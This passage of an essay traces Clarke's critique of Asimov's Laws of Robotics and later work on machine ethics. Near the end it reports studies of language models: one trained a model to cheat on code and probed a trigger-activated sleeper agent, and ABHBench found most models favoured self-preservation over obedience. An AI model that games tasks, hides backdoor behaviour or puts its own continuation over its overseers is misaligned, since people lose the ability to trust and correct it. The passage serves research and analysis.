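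An added law can create a conflict. Suppose an animal hospital tells its robot to help build a new model whose First Law protects animals as well as people. Law Two requires the robot to obey unless a higher law forbids it. The Procreation Law lets it help only if the new model will be subject to the Laws of Robotics. If "the Laws" means the current text, the robot must refuse, and people cannot use robots to update the Laws. If it means any text people have approved, anyone able to amend the text can have robots build something dangerous.

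The Procreation Law's rank is also unclear. It comes last in the list, which suggests that obedience outranks it, but its wording makes no exception for orders. If obedience does outrank it, the law can't prevent a robot from following an order to build another robot that is not subject to the Laws. Under the original Three Laws, the hospital's robot would obey unless it foresaw harm to a person.

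None of the new laws deals with the poisoned milk, because no law can give a robot knowledge it lacks. Clarke says even this set would not always ensure appropriate behaviour, and he offers it as a warning about complexity. Some readers have taken it for a proposal. The blog post *The New Laws of Robotics?*, which takes the list from a US Office of Naval Research report, introduces it as Clarke's attempt to fix the Laws.

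### From these Laws to any laws

Asimov's stories can show that particular rules fail, but Clarke's general conclusion needs an argument based on something all sets of rules share. He quotes a character in one of Asimov's novels who calls it a "fundamental truth of mathematics" that a contradiction is always possible, but Clarke gives no proof.

The claim does not hold for every set of rules. A robot can satisfy any list of pure prohibitions by standing still, unless the list prohibits that too. Contradictions appear when rules also require the robot to act, as the First Law does when someone is in danger. Simple machines also follow simple rules very reliably. A rule that stops a lift from moving with its doors open, for example, does not require a definition of humanity.

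Clarke's critique is much stronger when applied to general laws in a versatile machine, because repairing them means adding laws, and each new law introduces terms to interpret and has to be ranked among the others. Three laws make three pairs that might conflict. The extended set has nine provisions, counting the two parts of Laws Two and Three separately, which make 36 pairs. Many of those pairs will never conflict in practice, but a designer has to examine them all to find out. Clarke expects that a real attempt would also need political agreement about ethics, which would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

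Added complexity does not always make rules worse. In the Google DeepMind tests, automatic amendments made the Three Laws less effective, as Clarke might have predicted, but the best constitution was as long as a short book. Longer rules can evidently work better when given to a capable model, though they still leave many errors.

Several of the difficulties would remain even with the best-drafted rules. A robot will sometimes lack relevant facts, testers can try only some of the situations it will meet, and people's values will change after the designers have finished. These are good reasons not to make built-in laws the only control over a powerful general-purpose robot. Such laws could still be useful as one control among several, because human supervisors also lack facts and make mistakes.

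### What Clarke asked of professionals

Clarke's practical advice therefore concerns the people and organisations around the machine. He wants designers to consider everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. He cites consumer representatives who helped set requirements for electronic payment systems, and trade unions that negotiated over new technology. For large systems, he suggests that organisations might have to publish an independent assessment of the social effects and let the public discuss it before committing to the system.

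Clarke also wants designers to treat people as part of the system. A failure may begin with someone misreading a dial or acting on a misleading display, but programmers had learned to think of a computer as a closed box. He asks for systems that make users keep exercising their own expertise and do not present results with more authority than they deserve. The systems should also have backups and a way to keep working while someone repairs a fault.

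Clarke's advice on whether to delegate a decision to a machine depends on how structured the decision is. If a known procedure can settle it from well-defined data, a machine is a reasonable candidate. If not, a person should decide, perhaps with a computer's help, because people can notice when the usual criteria don't apply. Asimov's household robots lack this sense, and they tidy away evidence from a murder scene because nobody told them to leave it. Clarke also thinks people would rather suffer the mistakes of an "understandably incompetent human" than those of a machine they cannot understand.

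Clarke acknowledges that the boundary between structured and unstructured decisions moves as technology improves. One of Asimov's characters insists that "Find out what's wrong" is an order for a person and never for a robot, but programmers now routinely give AI coding tools much the same order. The advice to keep people in charge of unstructured decisions therefore needs regular review. A machine's competence still does not settle who should answer for its decisions.

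Clarke called for audits of the controls themselves, liability assigned in advance, and revisions to professional associations' codes of ethics. He wrote that the existing codes generally failed to reflect the effects of computer-enhanced machines or the weakness of the institutions that had to deal with them.

### Clarke's later work on AI

Clarke returned to these questions in three linked articles in 2019, and his view of built-in laws had hardened. In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, he writes that Asimov had "comprehensively demonstrated the futility of the idea" and that there is no way to encode human values in a machine. Asimov's stories cannot prove the first claim. The second now needs qualification, because language models agree with people about many everyday hazards without any explicit rules. Clarke's further claim that no machine can mediate conflicts between the values of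 different groups is stronger, since agreeing with most people does not settle a dispute between them.

In the same article, Clarke allows for some built-in controls, such as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed. He expects such controls to work least well where values conflict or circumstances vary and change quickly. This view is more defensible than his 1994 thesis because it explains why a governor can work even though the Three Laws do not.

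Clarke's views on human control have changed little. In *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he repeats his earlier advice that machines and people should each do what they do best. He sets out seven degrees of autonomy, from a machine that does nothing to one that acts without human involvement. In between, the machine may recommend an action for a person to approve, or announce one that a person can veto. He accepts full autonomy for low-level functions that happen too fast for a person to intervene. In *How to Avoid a 'Robot Apocalypse'* (2025), he calls the Laws an "insightful literary device" and argues again for AI as a tool that complements people and leaves them in control.

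Clarke also turned his advice into detailed instructions. *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* (Clarke, 2019) draws on 30 earlier documents to set out 50 principles for organisations that develop and use AI. They include assessing risks from the viewpoint of each affected group, keeping logs from which someone can reconstruct a decision, and having a person review decisions before the system acts. Clarke admits that the principles can conflict and that users will have to balance them. For instance, requiring human review may delay an action that is needed immediately for safety. Balancing conflicting rules was also a problem with the Three Laws, but here people do it in advance, and others can question them about it.

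Clarke's confidence in professional self-restraint changed most. In 1994 he wanted better codes of ethics. By 2019 he thought ethical discussion seldom had much influence on behaviour, and he described industry codes as generally a form of camouflage that holds off real regulation. He proposed co-regulation instead. Parliament would set the requirements and penalties, an independent body representing everyone affected would negotiate the detailed codes, and a regulator would enforce them. If negotiations failed, the responsible minister or commission could impose a code. He conceded that successful examples were hard to find, because powerful parties tend to dominate the negotiations and enforcement is often weak.

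Clarke's *Principles for the Responsible Application of Generative AI* (2025) adapts the 50 principles to systems that generate text and uses them to assess existing rules. The European Union's AI Act scored about 30%, against about 75% for the 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's own expert group. The scores measure how much of Clarke's list each document covers. They don't account for enforcement, although the Act is binding law and the guidelines are not. That difference matters a great deal by Clarke's own later argument.

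## The critique in machine ethics and in later warnings about AI

Few of the researchers who later wrote about the Three Laws cite Clarke's article, even where they agree with it. An early attempt to turn the First Law into working software was published in 1994, the same year as the second part of Clarke's article, and does not mention him.

### A First Law for planning programs

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, set out to make a planning program avoid harm. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal, and it may do damage in the process. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% might delete somebody's only copy of a paper. A construction robot might fill a pothole but leave its steamroller in the middle of the road.

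Weld and Etzioni replaced the word "harm" with a list of conditions that the agent must not disturb. Let *C* be a statement about the world, *W*₀ the state of the world at the start, and *W*ⱼ its state after the plan's *j*th action. A plan satisfies the constraint dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every instance of *C* and every step *j*,

if *C* holds in *W*₀, then *C* holds in *W*ⱼ.

For the disk agent, *C* could be "this file is on the backup tape or still exists". Deleting a file that is on the tape leaves the statement true, while deleting the only copy makes it false.

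Whenever the planner considers an action, it checks the effects against the list. It allows an effect that was already present at the start. If the action does damage only in certain circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances. It can also add a step that keeps the condition true, such as copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it drops the action and looks for another, and if it finds no safe plan, the agent should refuse the order.

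A milder constraint, called restore, requires the agent to put things back when it has finished, for instance by recompressing files it had to unpack. In Weld and Etzioni's strict ranking, dont-disturb constraints override orders, and orders override restore constraints.

Like other pure prohibitions, the dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, but that advantage disappears once the agent also has a duty to act. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to harm that people do to themselves, but they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It wouldn't know what people were trying to do, and might tidy up while someone was still working. If its information was incomplete, it might also neglect its work to keep checking for danger. Bostrom later made a similar objection to strict priority.

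Weld and Etzioni avoid Clarke's hardest cases by assuming that their planner has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. The planner therefore never has to weigh a broken wrist against a small chance of a death. They listed trade-offs and incomplete information among the open problems. A person also has to write the list of conditions and, because "harm" is ambiguous, decide what belongs on it. Still, the planner shows that a narrow set of prohibitions can work reliably in a closed setting.

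### What researchers told McCauley

Just over a decade later, Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, asked others in the field whether anyone could implement the Laws. He describes the enquiry on a university page, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. He e-mailed "a handful" of researchers he had met or whose papers he knew, and almost all replied. He published five replies, and he called the responses unscientific.

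None of the five thought the Laws were ready to put into a robot. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked how anyone would encode "come to harm" in a digital computer. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California wrote that roboticists did not take the Laws seriously enough to include them in textbooks. She agreed with the aims of the Laws, but said that real safety software is spread across a system and does not break down easily into a hierarchy of rules.

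David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, disliked the low rank of the Third Law. He argued that people make many mistakes when they program robots, so a robot should refuse a command to move faster or push harder than its design allows. Under the Three Laws, it would have to obey even if doing so broke it, unless someone might get hurt.

Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College replied that a robot able to recognise harm and foresee the results of its actions probably wouldn't run on simple rules. Its behaviour would emerge from many lower-level systems, and it would follow spoken rules about as well as people do. Engineers couldn't build the rules in, because they wouldn't know the internal language of those systems. This also describes today's language models rather well. Clarke had worried that designers would scatter a machine's values across its software. Blank's argument goes further and suggests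 that designers might not be able to find those values.

McCauley's 2007 article cites both parts of Clarke's critique. He concluded that roboticists should hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic Oath, a proposal close to Clarke's call for better codes of ethics.

In the fifth reply, Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham agreed that the Laws were vague and could conflict, but he also thought that implementing them would sometimes be wrong. He saw no reason to hold a robot to different ethical laws than people if it was as intelligent as a person and had as many friends and dependents.

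### Anderson's moral objection

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, developed a moral objection to the Laws that does not depend on the robot being a person's equal. She took it from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which a robot called Andrew wins his legal freedom and spends many years seeking recognition as a human being. Even once free, he must obey strangers under the Second Law, and two young men order him about and talk of taking him apart.

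Anderson's argument has four steps:

1. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing, meaning that its interests count in their own right. Candidates include the ability to suffer, self-consciousness and the ability to act morally. The more demanding tests have a cost, because they also exclude very young children.
2. If a robot like Andrew passes the right test, it is wrong to make him a slave, as the Three Laws do.
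3. If he fails it, people should still treat him with respect. Immanuel Kant denied that animals have moral standing but opposed cruelty to them, because someone who is cruel to animals tends to become cruel to people. Anderson applies this reasoning to robots like Andrew.
4. The Laws give robots no protection from abuse, and people would naturally take them as permission to treat robots as they like. They are therefore an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever the robot's moral status.

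The third step depends on a claim about human psychology that is more plausible for a robot that resembles a person than for a warehouse crane. The fourth can be challenged because, as Anderson concedes in a note, the Laws strictly place no duties on humans and give them no permissions. A society could therefore keep the Laws and separately ban the mistreatment of robots, but the Second Law would still require a robot to obey anyone who ignored the ban.

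Clarke also called the robots slaves, but he was asking whether the Laws would control them. An engineer could answer either his objection or Anderson's without addressing the other. Proof that robots have no moral standing would not answer Clarke's. Anderson's would remain even if the Laws worked perfectly, and would arguably be stronger, because a perfectly obedient robot could not escape an abusive owner.

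Anderson's 2007 article does not cite Clarke. In 2011, the collection *Machine Ethics* reprinted Clarke's article immediately before her chapter *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*. In that chapter, she adds that people's need to treat intelligent robots as slaves reveals a weakness in people, and that a machine like Andrew could well be more ethical than most people.

For now, she recommended building machines that advise people. She and her colleagues had begun with MedEthEx, a program that advises health-care workers about one kind of dilemma. It uses prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty conflicts with it. This is a form of weighted priority, but applied in a field narrow enough for experts to agree on many of the answers. A person still makes the decision, as Clarke recommended for unstructured problems, and nobody has to settle the machine's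 moral status first.

### Duties for people instead of robots

Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, proposed three laws of responsible robotics in 2009. They cite both parts of Clarke's article as rare exceptions to a general neglect of whether robots could perceive and reason well enough to follow Asimov's Laws. Their main complaint, however, is that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, and after an accident people will look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it. Their replacements are:

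- A human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to humans in ways that suit their roles.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control and is consistent with the other two laws.

Only the first law addresses a person, but all three tell designers what to build. Clarke had noticed that any passer-by could override the owner's orders, and the second law deals with this problem. Under it, a robot could ignore a hacker, or politely ask someone to have a superior confirm a request.

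Murphy and Woods's third law reflects research on accidents in which automation abruptly handed control back to people. They accept that some situations develop too fast for a person to handle. Their example is software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits and that a pilot may not be able to override. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes have since made that example more troubling, though the law would also have required a workable way for the pilots to take over.

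Much of their practical advice resembles Clarke's. They want robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and teams to have a safety plan and checklists. They also criticise research groups that would rather ask forgiveness than permission, such as a Carnegie Mellon team that drove an autonomous car across the United States in 1995 without all the necessary permits and had to stop in Kansas.

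Two British research councils took a similar approach. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, recalls in *Everyone should think about the ethics of the work they do* that the councils invited a couple of dozen people in 2010 to work on how robots would fit into British society, and that the group decided to write a set of principles. The councils published them in 2011:

- Nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans.
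- Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.
- Designers should make robots safe and secure.
- Robots should not exploit vulnerable users by evoking emotion or dependency, and people should never have to guess whether they are dealing with a machine or a person.
- Anyone should be able to find out who bears legal responsibility for a particular robot.

The last of these corresponds to Clarke's request that the law assign liability in advance. The principles contain no duty of obedience, and a robot doesn't have to understand any of them. This avoids problems of interpretation and deadlock inside the machine, but it also means that a robot can't use the principles to decide what to do when two people are in danger. Designers still have to decide that or leave it to the robot's judgement. Both sets of rules also depend on someone enforcing them, and Clarke later lost confidence in professional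 self-restraint.

### Asimov as a warning about AI

The film *I, Robot* brought the Laws to a mass audience in July 2004. Its central computer decides that it must control humanity to protect it, much as Clarke feared robots would under the Zeroth Law. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, built a website campaign around the film's release. In its May announcement, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), the institute promised to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws". Emerson (2004) wrote in the launch press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, that people often took the Laws seriously as a reasonable way to guide future AI.

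The campaign published essays with both practical and moral criticism, including "Too Simple to Be Safe" by Anders Sandberg and "Robot Oppression: Unethicality of the Three Laws" by G. Worley. The announcement credits the tradition to Asimov, which is not evidence that Clarke influenced the campaign.

The science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer came close to Clarke's general thesis in *Robot Ethics* (2007), an editorial for *Science*. He wrote that "all attempts to govern complex robotic behavior with coded strictures may be misguided", because a machine can follow its program exactly and still produce results nobody wanted.

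*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, treats reliance on the Laws as a common misconception. Its list of frequent questions includes why people can't just tell AIs to follow the Three Laws. The answer begins with the ambiguity of "harm". A home robot might stop its owner going out because traffic is dangerous, though confinement is harmful too. A medicine may have harmful side effects, but withholding it may also be harmful. The paper concludes that there would be "no way to follow this law". That is too strong, since doctors choose the lesser harm every day, and in the Google DeepMind tests language models' judgments matched people's on most everyday hazards.

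The survey's more important point is that no list of rules can ensure safety by itself. It names three problems that such a list would not address:

- **Goal drift** is a change in what an AI system pursues over time. Clarke worried that people would be unable to change a machine's values when they needed to. Here the values change when nobody wants them to, and the text of the rules stays the same.
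- **Proxy gaming** occurs when a system exploits a measurable stand-in for what people want. A system trained to get high safety ratings may learn to please the raters. The fault then lies in how it learned the rule, before any question arises of applying it.
- **Competitive pressure** leads companies or countries to take risks because their rivals do. Clarke had part of this idea. He warned professionals against an "economic imperative" to do whatever can be done more efficiently, and a "marketing imperative" to meet any demand. But he did not describe a race in which a careful developer loses to a careless one.

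The first two matter more for systems that learn than for the programs Clarke knew, whose rules people had written line by line. The survey's answer about Asimov leaves out much of what Clarke thought practical, including audits of the controls, liability assigned in advance and the duties of professionals. Elsewhere the survey discusses organisations at length and recommends a strong safety culture and several overlapping defences. The answer cites nobody, so a reader looking for the detailed case against the Laws would not learn from it that Clarke had made one.

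### Whether Asimov meant the Laws to fail

Asimov's own statements do not support the claim, often made by people who use the Laws as a warning, that he wrote them to show that rules fail. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, calls the Laws a plot device and points out that the stories usually concern robots that follow them and still go astray, which is a fair description of many of the stories.

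Asimov devised the Laws because he wanted robots that were safe machines, and in 1981 he answered yes when asked whether the Laws would govern real ones. McCauley concluded from the essays that Asimov fully believed future robots would have the Laws. Asimov did say they were ambiguous enough to supply plots, but he added that he kept finding new angles "to my great relief", which doesn't suggest that he planned to discredit them. Clarke also assumes that Asimov began by believing in the Laws, since his thesis is that the stories disprove "the contention that he began with".

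Anderson has the best evidence that Asimov changed his mind about the Laws. She argues that he rejected them in "The Bicentennial Man", where the reader clearly sides with Andrew. But the story appeared five years before his 1981 defence of the Laws, and it shows that they would be unjust to a robot like Andrew, not that they would fail to control him. The stories can still be good evidence against the Laws, even though he drew the opposite conclusion.

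### The Laws in recent work on language models

Researchers now also use the Laws as a convenient short statement of ethics. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) used them to counter emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

Kolář trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to cheat on coding tasks. During the training, a frozen copy of the model assessed answers against the Three Laws and labelled each one ethical, neutral or non-ethical. When an answer failed, the system generated a compliant alternative and trained the model to prefer it. The quantity that training minimised was

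*L* = *L*(task) + 0.1 × *L*(preference),

so the ethical correction had only a small weight beside the main task. A larger model then rated the trained model's answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average alignment score was 91 with the correction and 85 without it. The best of the four rival methods, which adjusts the model's internal representations, scored 90.

The wording of the Laws made little difference to this result. Kolář got almost the same results when he added the Zeroth Law, or replaced the Laws with the question "what would Jesus do?" or the legal standard of a reasonable person. The model had evidently already learned a general concept of ethical behaviour, which any of these prompts could invoke. The correction protected the model's conduct in other conversations, but left it as good as before at cheating on code, which Kolář had trained it to do.

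Kolář also tried the method on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger sets off hidden bad behaviour. The self-assessment found nothing wrong until the trigger appeared. Clarke, whom Kolář does not cite, had drawn a similar lesson from Asimov's robots with half a First Law, which behaved like other robots until someone was in danger.

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the Laws to measure what models choose when they play the robot. It used six chapters of the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player controls androids who must decide whether to obey, protect or abandon people. The models saw screenshots and dialogue and chose among the game's options, with no rules to follow. Three of the researchers rated the options in 30 decisions as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant to harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. They scored the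 three separately because Asimov's ranking is known to produce conflicts, a weakness for which the paper cites not Clarke but a 2010 article on robot ethics by Kush Agrawal.

The scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that favourable and unfavourable choices balance. The table gives five of the twelve models.

| Model | Harmlessness | Obedience | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 0.684 | 0.351 | 0.543 |
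| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.631 | 0.459 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.608 | 0.284 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.371 | 0.469 | 0.619 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored below 0.5 for obedience, and ten scored above 0.5 for self-preservation. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The individual decisions are more informative. In one chapter, a violent father orders the android to stay still while he threatens his child. GLM-4.5V always protected the child, while GPT-4o mini did so in 9.7% of its choices. GPT-4.1 also protected the child every time, but it took the father's gun, and its later choices led to his death.

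Under Asimov's ranking, disobeying the father is correct because the First Law overrides his order. With separate scores, the same choice raises the harmlessness score and lowers the obedience score. A low obedience score may reflect either good judgement or unreliability, so the reader has to examine the decisions to find out which. Li and colleagues also combine the scores into a measure of autonomy, using weights they chose, in which self-preservation counts as much as the other two together.

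The models' choices also depended on how a dilemma was presented. Li and colleagues compared a short written dilemma about shooting an android to obtain information with the matching scene in the game. For nine of the twelve models, choices differed significantly between the two versions, on a fairly lenient statistical test. GPT-4.1 mini always shot the android in the written version and never did in the game. The order of the options also affected o3-mini, which took the father's gun 64.4% of the time when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second.
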